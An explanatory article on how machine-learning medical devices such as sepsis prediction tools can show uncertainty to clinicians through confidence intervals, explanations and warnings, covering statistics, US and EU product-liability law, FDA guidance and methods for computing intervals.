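# Confidence intervals, explanations and warnings in machine-learning medical devices: how to flag uncertainty to clinicians

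## What do a confidence value, an explanation and a warning each tell a clinician?

Machine-learning medical devices are software products that estimate something about a patient from patterns in the records or images of earlier patients. Some mark suspicious areas on a scan. Others turn vital signs and blood results into the probability of a disease. Sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection that damages the organs, has attracted many of them, because early treatment helps and the early signs are easy to mistake for something else. One example is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which in 2024 became the first AI diagnostic for sepsis with authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, describe how it works: a clinician orders it like a laboratory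 test, and the result page shows a probability of sepsis, one of four risk categories, and the measurements that weighed most in the calculation. (Several of them work for the manufacturer.)

Machine-learning medical devices make mistakes, and a clinician who cannot tell which outputs are wrong has to trust or distrust them all equally. A manufacturer can give her a measure of confidence in the prediction, an explanation of what drove it, or a warning to take care. Yiannos Tolias argued in 2019 that a measure of confidence or an explanation may itself be the warning a manufacturer owes the physician. Whether either works as a warning depends on what the clinician can learn from it.

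### One patient at 40%

Take a hypothetical case. An emergency physician is looking after a man with a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and the sepsis tool shows a risk of 40%. Suppose the screen has room for one more line, and the line could be any of these:

- "Interval: 25 to 55%."
- "Lactate raised the risk most."
- "This patient is unlike the training data."

The range of 25 to 55% is a confidence interval, which shows how much the estimated risk would vary if the developers had used other training data or built a different model. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask how different the predictions would be if someone developed the model again using another sample of the same size from the same population.

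How much the interval's width matters to the physician depends mainly on the risk at which she would act. If she gives antibiotics to anyone above 20%, every value from 25 to 55% leads to the same prescription, and she can ignore the interval. If she acts at 30%, the interval includes her threshold, and she has a reason to find out more. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a paper on how many patients a model's developers need, argues that even an interval from 30 to 95% may not matter if the whole range still counts as high risk. The patient's situation also matters. Riley and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with an interval from 0.1 to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably skip the biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more information.

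"Lactate raised the risk most" is a feature-level explanation, which describes how much each input contributed to the prediction. Lactate is a blood measurement that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, but it also rises for reasons unrelated to infection, such as a recent seizure. If the physician knows that the man had a seizure in the ambulance, the explanation is useful because she can judge his risk to be lower than 40%. But her doubt comes from what she knows about the patient, and the same explanation could appear whether the model had learned from ten thousand similar patients or from four.

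An explanation also covers only the model's inputs. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied CORONET, a tool that advises on hospital admission for cancer patients with COVID-19. It draws a bar for each feature, with the length showing the size of the contribution and the colour showing whether it favours admission or discharge. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, not cancer emergencies such as a dangerous reaction to chemotherapy. The researchers designed two of their ten test cases around this omission.

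The line about the training data means that the 40% has little evidence to support it, not that sepsis is more or less likely. Developers use the term dataset shift for a difference between the patients a model was trained on and those it is now used on. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give the example of software that locates organs on a scan and is used on a person whose organs are mirrored left to right. The interval may not reveal such a problem. Riley and colleagues caution that intervals computed from data that do not represent the target population may be unreliable, so an interval can be narrow even when the prediction should not be trusted.

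COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, already produces this third kind of message. It compares each patient's data with stored examples and labels poor matches "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, tested it on more than six million prediction windows, the successive moments at which the model assesses a patient. It labelled roughly 20% of the windows indeterminate among patients without sepsis and 8% among those with it. The researchers acknowledge that it is not obvious how a clinician should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score, and one of their suggestions is to order further laboratory tests.

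### Three things that go by the name of confidence

People use "confidence" to mean the predicted probability, the interval around it, or the device's average accuracy in testing. A device can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Kompa and colleagues call the predicted probability the most straightforward measure of a model's confidence. Confidence is high when the value is near 0 or 1 and low when it is near 0.5. If a screen reads "sepsis, 0.92", the score is the model's predicted probability that the patient has sepsis. The 40% prediction for the man in the emergency department is close to 0.5, so it indicates low confidence.

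The interval measures how stable that probability is. A model might put a patient at 50% with an interval from 49 to 51%, in which case the estimate is very firm but the patient is still as likely to have the condition as not. The probability alone doesn't show how stable it is. Kompa and colleagues retrained a simple heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled datasets and compared two patients with average risks of 55% and 65%. The predictions for one patient spread about twice as widely as for the other (standard deviations of 15.3 and 7.6 percentage points). Stability depends heavily on how many patients the developers had. Riley and colleagues built one model of death after a heart attack from 40,830 patients and another from 500. In the smaller model, one person's risk of 24% had an interval from about 8 to 58%.

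Average accuracy describes how well a device performs across many patients. Developers often report it as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Watson and colleagues found an AUC of 0.82 for the Sepsis ImmunoScore across 6,027 hospital encounters. Because that figure is the same for every patient, it cannot help a physician identify which patient's score is doubtful. It also may not hold at her hospital, since the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the seven hospitals in the study. Kompa and colleagues similarly contrast the average five-year survival for a type of cancer with a survival estimate based on one patient's clinical features, which is more useful to that patient.

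A clinician can read 40% as a patient's risk of sepsis only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose the tool showed 40% for 200 patients last year. If 80 of them had sepsis, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 had it, the observed rate was 25%, and a physician who treats at a threshold of 30% has been treating patients she would have left untreated had the tool shown the correct figure.

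Watson and colleagues report good calibration for the ImmunoScore, with an average gap of about 3.8 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Other models are less well calibrated when applied to new patients. Riley and colleagues show an example in which a model estimated a 20% risk of breast cancer recurrence for some new patients, but their actual risk was between about 25% and 45%.

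However, good calibration alone does not make a device useful. In the ImmunoScore study, 35.2% of the patients had sepsis. A device that displayed 35% for every patient would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped clinicians tell which patients had sepsis.

### When to order a test and when to decide

Suppose the tool is well calibrated and the man's interval is narrow, 39 to 41%. The physician still does not know whether he has sepsis. Riley and colleagues give the example of a 30% risk of death within five years. Of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 70 will be alive after five years and 30 will not, and nobody can say which group a particular person will be in. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It is inherent in the outcome, given the model's inputs, so training on more patients will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from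 having too little data to estimate the model precisely, and it shrinks as the data grow. The interval is an attempt to measure epistemic uncertainty.

The physician's next step depends on which of the two she mostly faces. If the interval crosses her threshold, or the patient is unlike the training data, she should look for better information before relying on the 40%. Kompa and colleagues suggest requesting additional laboratory values for patients with highly uncertain predictions. If the interval is narrow and the useful results are already back, she gains little by waiting. She has to decide based on the 40% risk, weighing antibiotics that six in ten such patients do not need against a delay that could harm the other four.

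"More data" can mean more patients in the training set or more information about this patient. More training patients would narrow the interval, but the clinician can't add them while she is treating him. She can order another test, which gives the model a new input. His estimated risk might then move from 40% to 70%, or to 12%, and the test would have removed some of the uncertainty that had seemed inherent. The width of the interval alone therefore can't establish whether a test will help. A test is worth ordering when its result could move the risk across the threshold at which she would act.

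The developers of a later COMPOSER system built a version of this step into the software. When a patient's score falls within what *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* calls a "high uncertainty interval", the system passes the case to a large language model, which works through 19 possible diagnoses, among them conditions that mimic sepsis. (The phrase there denotes a band of scores in which few positive predictions prove correct. It is not a confidence interval around one patient's risk.)

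### From a number to a message

A warning is any message intended to make the clinician take care. It may be attached to a single prediction or appear in the device's labelling, the written information that comes with the device. A warning in the labelling is the same for every patient, so the clinician must notice when a particular patient fits the description.

A message about a single prediction can be a feature-level explanation, a passive flag, an interruptive alert or an abstention. A passive flag is a mark beside the prediction or in the record that requires no response, such as a small grey triangle next to the 40%. An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until she answers or dismisses it. A device that abstains withholds its prediction, or displays "don't know", once its uncertainty passes a threshold. Kompa and colleagues favour a mild form of abstention in which the clinician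 can still see the number, with a clear signal that a human should look again.

Designers can combine an interruptive alert, an explanation and abstention in one product. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how COMPOSER ran in two emergency departments in San Diego. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert showed the main reasons for the score and prompted the nurse to choose a response, such as notifying the physician. The model set unfamiliar cases aside as indeterminate.

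Many devices have no way to abstain. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, five of them radiologists, for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn’t know" and always provides an answer. Interviewees repeatedly worried that a tool that answers where a physician would remain unsure can make a case seem more certain than it is. They also saw AI as most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where they had least confidence in its output.

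Eleven interviews, seven of them with staff of a single university hospital, cannot show how common the complaint is, and they cover physicians' opinions of such software rather than how they use it. The complaint fits what Kompa and colleagues found in the research literature five years earlier, when four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain from a prediction. It also fits the CORONET study, in which 22 of 23 healthcare professionals wanted to know the uncertainty of a decision tool's recommendation and 20 wanted to know the features behind it.

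### How the response can go wrong

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following the device when it is wrong. For example, the physician thinks the man looks septic, but the tool shows a 3% risk, so she sends him home, and he has sepsis. The FDA's authorisation letter for the ImmunoScore (2024) lists over-reliance and misreading of the results among the risks to health. Under-reliance means disregarding the device when it is right. For example, the tool puts the man in the highest risk category, but the physician has seen it fail before, so she waits too long.

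Both definitions assume that someone can tell when the device was wrong, which is difficult when its output is only a probability. If the man given a 40% risk of sepsis turns out not to have it, the tool made no error, since six in ten such patients don't. Researchers therefore tend to measure over-reliance with outputs that amount to a recommendation. CORONET, for example, advises admission or discharge, and senior oncologists approved the correct decision for each test case. Wysocki and colleagues could then count the participants who followed the tool's wrong advice in the two cases built around its blind spot.

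Alert fatigue is the decline in clinicians' response as alerts become frequent or mostly false. At the threshold the San Diego team chose, COMPOSER detected 80% of sepsis cases in earlier testing, and its positive predictive value was 20.1%, meaning that about four in five alerts were false. A nurse who dismissed an alert would usually have been right. Boussina and colleagues say that such false alerts often lead to alarm fatigue and mistrust.

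A designer who guards against one of these failures can easily make another worse. An interruptive alert for every wide interval might keep the physician from relying too much on an uncertain 40% estimate, but it would also add to the alerts she has learned to dismiss. A note that the patient is unlike the training data might keep her from trusting a bad estimate, but it might also lead her to reject a good one.

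## What must a manufacturer tell clinicians about an uncertain prediction?

Suppose the emergency physician sends the man with the 40% risk home, and he dies of sepsis the next day. His family could sue the manufacturer for failing to warn the physician how uncertain the estimate was, and a court would have to decide what warning would have been adequate. No general rule in the United States or the European Union expressly requires a device to show an interval or an explanation for each patient. In *Explainable AI in Medicine, Confidence Intervals and Warnings*, Tolias (2019) argued that the ordinary duty to warn may require one anyway, at least for some predictions. He was a lawyer at the European Commission, writing in a personal capacity, and he based his argument mostly on American cases about drugs, vaccines and consumer products.

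### From the drug label to the single prediction

Tolias first considers when a manufacturer must give a warning. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a case about a polio vaccine, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must warn when the risk, weighed against the benefit, calls for a real choice by the patient or doctor. A device that helps diagnose sepsis or recommends chemotherapy easily meets that test, because following a wrong output can kill the patient.

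New York's highest court said in *Martin v. Hacker* (1993) that an adequate warning for a prescription drug should give specific, detailed information about the drug's risks. Judges consider whether the warning is accurate, clear and consistent, and whether it conveys the risk with enough intensity. A federal appeals court, in *Pavlides v. Galveston Yacht Basin* (1984), required a product warning to catch the user's attention, give a fair indication of the specific risks, and be as intense as the size of the risk justifies. The line "AI predictions may be inaccurate" at the foot of the sepsis screen would fail almost all of these tests, because it names no specific risk and looks the same whether the patient resembles many in the model's training data or none.

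Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by giving adequate information to the prescriber, who passes on what the patient needs to consent. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that a drug company that warned the doctor properly is not liable if the doctor fails to pass the warning on. A manufacturer can therefore write for a reader with medical training. "Interval: 25 to 55%" may be enough for an emergency physician even if it would mean little to the patient. A wearable device that reports directly to its owner has no intermediary, so its manufacturer may have to write for a lay reader.

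Medical training is not training in machine learning, however. American law excuses manufacturers from warning expert users about dangers that those users know or should know, and a manufacturer might argue that physicians should know that models fail on unusual patients. Tolias thinks this defence would be hard to sustain while the technology is new and physicians differ so much in what they understand of it. (He treats the learned intermediary doctrine as the medical version of this defence. They do different work: the doctrine settles who must receive the warning, and the defence concerns whether anyone must.)

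A manufacturer could publish the device's accuracy, the share of its predictions that were correct in testing. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has suggested something similar for self-driving cars, where crash data from a whole fleet could supply the warning about the risk of a crash. Tolias thinks accuracy figures would help physicians but would often be too general for the patient in front of them. Rare diseases provide few training examples, so average accuracy may be a poor guide to how well the device predicts them. Physicians sometimes disagree about the diagnoses that developers use as correct answers in training. Clinical staff may also selectively record results that fit what they already suspect, and the model then learns from those records.

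Source code and training data would be even less useful to most physicians. A generic caution is also inadequate, according to Geistfeld's discussion of drug labels. A company that knows how often a side effect occurs, and how bad it is, cannot meet its duty by saying only that the drug may have side effects.

Tolias suggests that in at least some cases the device should show how certain each prediction is, which would matter most for rare and complex patients. That figure can give false reassurance, so some cases might also need an explanation. He also draws on the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who observed that a physician using a black-box algorithm cannot check its recommendation against what she knows and can only accept or reject it. An explanation might mark the part of a scan that the model relied on, list several options with their pros and cons, or give reasons for recommending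 aggressive chemotherapy. The physician could then decide whether to follow the prediction or seek another opinion, and she would have something to tell the patient.

All this assumes that the manufacturer knew about the risk or could have found out. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a company is not liable for failing to warn of risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen at the time of sale or discovered by reasonable testing. Tolias uses *Moran v. Faberge* (1974) to answer a manufacturer who might say that it could not have foreseen a mistake about this particular man. In that case, a teenager had poured cologne over a lit candle, and Maryland's highest court asked only whether the harm fell within a general field of danger that the company should have anticipated. Any developer can anticipate that a model will perform badly on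 some patients. The developer cannot name those patients in advance, but a signal computed for each prediction might identify them when the model is used.

Tolias discusses trade-offs between feasible solutions without proposing a specific one, and leaves the right form of explanation to further research. How much a device should show would depend on how serious the possible injury is, how urgent the decision is, whether the medical goal is clear, and how much delay and confusion extra information would cause. These factors conflict in the emergency department. Missed sepsis can kill the man, which is a reason to tell the physician more, but she has only minutes to read the information and decide.

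### When documentation is not enough

A manufacturer could try to meet its duty with documentation, such as forty pages on the training data, the labels and the model's known weaknesses. Tolias considers a similar case. Most American courts, however, hold that a warning does not excuse an unsafe design. Geistfeld gives the example of a car sold with a notice that it has no airbags. A court can still find the car defective if airbags would have been worth their cost.

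The comparison uses three quantities. PL is the expected harm, meaning the probability of an injury multiplied by its cost. B(comply) is what it costs users to follow the warning, and B(redesign) is what it would cost to remove the danger by changing the product. A court may find the design defective, however complete the warning, when

B(redesign) < B(comply) < PL.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the sepsis tool's unreliable predictions injure one patient in 1,000 and cost an average of $1 million per injury, so that PL is $1,000 per patient. Having a physician and a data scientist compare every patient with the forty pages might cost $300 per patient. If the manufacturer could display an interval and a note about unfamiliar patients for $5 per patient, the inequality would hold (5 < 300 < 1,000), and the family could argue that the manufacturer should have built the display.

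Tolias concludes that intervals and explanations may protect a manufacturer from claims of defective design as well as inadequate warning. But an interval places a burden on the physician, who has to read it and act on it. If the manufacturer could have corrected the fault with less burden by retraining the model, the interval is no better a defence than the airbag notice. The calculation also assumes that the display would prevent the injuries, which experiments would have to test.

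### From a class of users to one patient

The argument is hardest to defend where it moves from warnings for everyone who uses a product to warnings about one prediction. In *Martin v. Hacker* the warning was the same for every patient who took the drugs, and the court found it adequate. A judge could agree with everything Tolias says about specificity and still accept well-written labelling that named the groups of patients for whom the model had little data.

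Tolias replies that a machine-learning model generalises from past cases to new ones, so a description written in advance cannot always cover how it will perform. This is partly persuasive, but drugs also affect each patient differently, and these cases do not require drug companies to predict individual reactions. A better reason to treat the devices differently from drugs is that software can often compute a signal of uncertainty for each patient at little cost. A manufacturer that can produce this signal but does not display it starts to look as if it is withholding information about a known risk.

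Tolias defines a confidence interval as the model's indication of its certainty about a specific prediction, and writes that a "low ML confidence interval" signals a higher risk in following the prediction. This phrase confuses a low confidence score with a wide interval, but a prediction can have one without the other. For example, a prediction of 90% with an interval from 45 to 98% has a high confidence score and a wide interval, so a device that flagged only low scores would give no warning.

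This confusion weakens the legal argument too, because *Pavlides* requires a fair indication of the specific risk. A physician who sees "low confidence" cannot tell whether the odds for her patient are close to even or the model lacks evidence about people like him, and she should respond differently in each case.

Intervals and explanations also usually depend on the same training data as the prediction itself. Tolias concedes this for the interval: the developers' choice of features and labels affects it, so the interval can give a false sense of high performance. He adds the explanation to compensate, but it has the same weakness. If the developers identified past sepsis cases from billing codes that missed a third of them, a model trained on enough of these records would give estimates about a third too low, with narrow intervals. The explanation would list lactate and blood pressure,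 as a physician would expect, and she would have no reason to suspect an error.

An explanation can sometimes reveal a flaw in how a model was trained. Tolias cites research by Julia Winkler and colleagues showing that surgical markings on the skin could cause errors in a skin-cancer model. A map of the image regions behind the prediction might show a dermatologist that the model had responded to the ink. She could recognise this error because the ink is visible and obviously irrelevant, but nothing on the screen would show her which diagnoses were missing from the training data.

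For the same reason, Tolias claims too much when he suggests that explanations could meet part of the manufacturer's duty to warn after sale. Courts have traditionally required makers of drugs and medical devices to keep testing and monitoring them once they are in use. In the billing-code example, a manufacturer or hospital could find the error by comparing predictions with outcomes across hundreds of patients, which a physician reading one explanation at a time cannot do.

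### How detail can weaken a warning

In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp.* (1999), a man removed the guards from a saw despite warnings not to, and the blade flew off and injured him. He argued that the warnings should have told him this could happen. A federal appeals court found them adequate. It observed that adding more and more detail to labels not only increases printing costs but can also make the warnings less effective overall.

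Tolias cites this passage and accepts that more information is not always better. The facts of the case support him even less than the passage does. The saw's warnings told users to keep the guards on and mentioned serious injury, but omitted the specific danger that the blade could fly off. A manufacturer could use the reasoning in that case to defend "Repeat lactate before relying on this score" against the complaint that it showed no interval. Tolias's discussion of *Liriano v. Hobart* (1999) leads to a similar conclusion. The court compared a road sign that warns only of a steep grade ahead with one that also directs drivers to a detour. An interval is more like the first sign, because it shows the physician that the estimate is uncertain but leaves her to work out what to do.

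Liability may also push manufacturers to give too many warnings. A company may face a lawsuit for failing to flag a bad prediction, but rarely for flagging too many good ones, because patients cannot easily trace an injury to an excess of warnings. Clinicians who see mostly needless warnings tend to stop reading them.

### Who is to blame after a warning

Tolias expects the disclosure to improve care, keep patients better informed and better shield the manufacturer from liability, but if the manufacturer is shielded, someone else has to bear the loss. Suppose the screen read "Interval: 25 to 55%" and the physician discharged the man. The manufacturer can point to the warning, and the family's lawyer can ask her why she ignored it. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, an adequate warning to her may end the failure-to-warn claim against the company. *Liability challenges in AI medical technologies*,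 a briefing from the industry associations MedTech Europe and BVMed, says malpractice law would hold clinicians liable for harm that results from failing to evaluate an AI recommendation critically.

Whether this is fair depends on what she could have done with the warning. If the warning was that the lactate result was missing, she could have ordered the test. If it was that the model had been trained on few patients like him, she could have set the score aside and relied on her own examination. But if the interval is wide for a third of all patients because the developers had too little data, the warning moves the liability to her and does little to reduce the risk. She can't investigate that many patients, and the manufacturer is in a much better position to narrow the intervals.

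An explanation can also lead a physician to over-rely on a model when it is wrong, and she may be held responsible for the result. Tolias counts it as a benefit that an explanation may persuade a physician to follow the model after she first reached a different conclusion, but this is a benefit only when the model is right.

### Later commentators and the courts

Tolias planned to develop the link between intervals, explanations and warnings in further work. Other lawyers have since spent much of their effort on the prior question of whether software counts as a product. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, an article from the international law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that American courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly when it gives information or advice. The firm adds that probabilistic outputs complicate the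 usual approach to warnings.

Evans and Pasquale argue in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that FDA's involvement matters because software it regulates seemingly has the status of a medical product. On this view, a family could bring a product claim over a sepsis tool more easily than over a mistake in a textbook. Tolias mostly avoids the question, reasoning that courts judge a warning by much the same factors whether the claim is for negligence or for a defective product. That is plausible for the content of the warning, but the family would still have to choose a claim and show that it applies.

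No published decision appears to have settled whether the maker of a medical AI device must warn about an individual prediction. The closest American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a companion chatbot, including failure to warn, to proceed past the first stage. The ruling did not decide whether the company's warnings were adequate, and the public uses the chatbot without a physician as intermediary.

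Other proposals concern what a manufacturer should disclose about the device as a whole. Gerke, a law professor who compares American and European liability for black-box AI, has called for labels modelled on the nutrition facts on packaged food. Coleman's *Generalization Uncertainty* (2026) addresses doubt about whether a device will produce accurate outputs for the patients it is used on. He cites a 2025 study by Branden Lee and colleagues, in which AI devices that lacked clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary of his paper by the think tank Paragon Health Institute, criticises several existing remedies as costly and insufficiently individualised, including asking physicians to review whether the training data suit their patients. Tolias also found average accuracy insufficiently individualised. This criticism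 suggests that a nutrition-style label could help a hospital choose a device but would do less for a physician judging one score.

### The American rules in late 2026

The rules that bear on uncertainty, explanation and warning differ a good deal in their legal force.

| Text | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support software | No | Revised January 2026 |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled device software | No | January 2025 |
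| FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices | No, and not guidance either | August 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Applies since May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, once they apply | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Yes, through national law | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| ISO 14971 (risk management) | Voluntary standard | Current edition from 2019 |

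US federal law requires manufacturers to include adequate warnings in a device's labelling, and FDA can attach binding conditions, called special controls, to a type of device it authorises. But most of what FDA has written about uncertainty and explanation is guidance, which describes the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding.

The most detailed example is FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, and the guidance explains which. One condition for exclusion is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that a final version was issued in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias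 and Clinical Practice* (2026) dates the latest revision to 6 January, while Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, dates a further reissue to 29 January.

To meet that condition, FDA recommends that the output include relevant information about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted inputs. In one of its examples, a tool tracks the daily step count of a patient with lung disease and notes days with missing data and any large swings in the counts. In another, a tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. FDA considers that tool a device, partly because the clinician cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation. The agency also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available.

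These recommendations are close to what Tolias wanted, but they are meant for different products, those whose developers want to stay outside device regulation. Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alert is a device, however good its explanations are. FDA reasons that clinicians in urgent situations cannot adequately consider other information, so they are more likely to over-rely on the software. A tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events can fall outside FDA's enforcement focus, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. In effect, FDA accepts an explanation as a substitute for device regulation only when the clinician has time to study it, so it would not accept one in the case of the physician with the septic man.

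FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers the sepsis tool. It recommends labelling that describes the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations in language users can understand. This labelling is the same for every patient, so it does not close the gap Tolias identified.

FDA is considering going further for generative devices, which produce text or other open-ended output. On 18 August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and it is accepting comments until 19 October. FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises the ten kinds of test FDA is considering. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to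 a clinician, and a device that shows false confidence about contested or outdated information would fail on safety.

The proposed tests also penalise excessive caution. A device could score lower for refusing too many requests, and FDA would count sending every patient to the emergency department as a harm. Innolitics reports that adding a stock disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not make FDA consider an output that directs action any less directive.

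FDA's advisers shared its interest in uncertainty. At an advisory committee meeting about generative devices, members listed uncertainty estimates for the data and the model among the things a manufacturer should describe to the agency, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. This may be because generative devices are hard to test. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that FDA acknowledges in the discussion paper that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing on a representative sample. If so, the manufacturer could not offer even the reliable average that Tolias found too general, and a signal about the individual answer would matter more.

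### The European rules

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for users such as hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override it. These duties cover AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, including most diagnostic software.

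The words "where applicable" require a manufacturer to describe any explanations its device can give, but do not clearly require it to build that ability into the device. A regulator might still decide that a physician cannot interpret "40%" correctly without some idea of how certain the estimate is, in which case the general duty would support Tolias's position. The duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

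The new Product Liability Directive will matter sooner. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy Consumers Will Drive the Next Wave of AI Lawsuits* gives December 2024 as the date it came into effect, but that is when it entered into force. The directive defines software as a product, which settles for Europe a question that is still open in American courts.

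A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its labelling and instructions when deciding this. MedTech Europe and BVMed accept that inadequate warnings can be a defect under EU law. However, according to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Displaying an interval would therefore protect a European manufacturer less than Tolias expected it to protect an American one.

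The directive also helps claimants when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. If the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Records of the intervals and explanations shown for each patient could help the manufacturer do so, but they could also show that the device's predictions for the man had been uncertain for hours and that its design had given nobody a reason to act.

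### Why a warning ranks last

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets an order for dealing with a risk: make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information and training for users. Annex I of the EU Medical Device Regulation makes this order binding. Information comes last because, unlike a better design, a warning protects the patient only if a busy clinician notices it, understands it and responds correctly.

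Suppose the developers discover that the sepsis tool underestimates the risk for patients on dialysis. They should first try to improve the design by collecting more data on these patients and retraining the model. If that does not solve the problem, they could add a protective measure, such as software that recognises a dialysis patient and withholds the score. COMPOSER does something like this when it labels unfamiliar cases indeterminate. They should use a sentence in the labelling, or a note beside the score, only for the risk that remains, even if a note would be cheaper than the other measures.

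In this ranking, intervals and explanations count as information, since they have no effect unless the clinician uses them. An interruptive alert is harder to classify. The EU regulation includes alarms among the protective measures, so a manufacturer might argue that an alert that interrupts the clinician ranks above a passive flag. The manufacturer would then have a regulatory reason to interrupt clinicians more often, which would increase the risk of alert fatigue.

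ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control measure is effective and to consider whether it creates new risks. Tolias suggests that an explanation, an interval or both would meet the duty to warn in the great majority of cases. But a manufacturer that relies on an interval to control a risk needs evidence that clinicians who see it make fewer mistakes. If it relies on an interruptive alert, it should also find out how often clinicians dismiss correct alerts.

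## How is the uncertainty of one patient's prediction calculated, and what does it guarantee?

The model produces only the man's 40%, so a manufacturer that wants to print "25 to 55%" beside it has to calculate that range separately. One way is to build many versions of the model and measure how much their predictions for him differ. This gives an interval but doesn't guarantee how often it will be right. Developers can also compare the model's past predictions with known diagnoses, and use the result to list every diagnosis the model cannot rule out for a new patient. This list comes with a guarantee, but probably a weaker one than a clinician would assume.

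### Retraining the model a thousand times

To learn how much a prediction depends on the training data, a developer would ideally collect 1,000 new datasets and train a model on each. The bootstrap imitates this with a single dataset. If the dataset holds 300 patients, a computer draws 300 from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some patients appear two or three times and about 37% not at all. The computer trains a model on this sample and records the predicted risk for the patient of interest. It repeats the process until it has 1,000 risks, then discards the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range of the remaining 950 is a 95% interval.

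For the two heart-disease patients of Kompa and colleagues, the standard deviations were 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points. (One sentence in the paper swaps them.) If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, the interval is about 40 to 70% for the first patient's prediction of 55%, and about 35 to 95% for the second patient's prediction of 65%.

A small training sample is one cause of a wide spread. In simulations by Riley and colleagues with very small samples, the estimates for one person could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. A wide spread can also mean that the developers had few patients like this one in their data. Riley and colleagues also describe a model of emergency care during chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups, which could not be seen from the point estimates alone.

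The bootstrap works with any kind of model, and it can repeat choices such as which laboratory values to include, so the interval reflects those choices too. Its main drawback is that the device needs all 1,000 models to calculate an interval for a new patient or, for a simple regression, a table of how uncertain its coefficients are. CRASH, an online calculator for head injuries, has the information it needs and gives one hypothetical 54-year-old patient a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Most published models come with neither the bootstrap models nor the table, so a hospital that buys one cannot easily add intervals later. The hospital can compare predictions with outcomes among its own patients and put a range around each level of risk, but everyone with the same score then gets the same range.

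### Cheaper substitutes for neural networks

Retraining a large neural network 1,000 times would usually take too long, so an ensemble uses only a handful of networks, trained on the same patients' data but from different random starting settings. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread measures its uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The software runs the patient's data through it many times, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time. This changes the answer slightly from run to run, and the spread of the answers measures the uncertainty.

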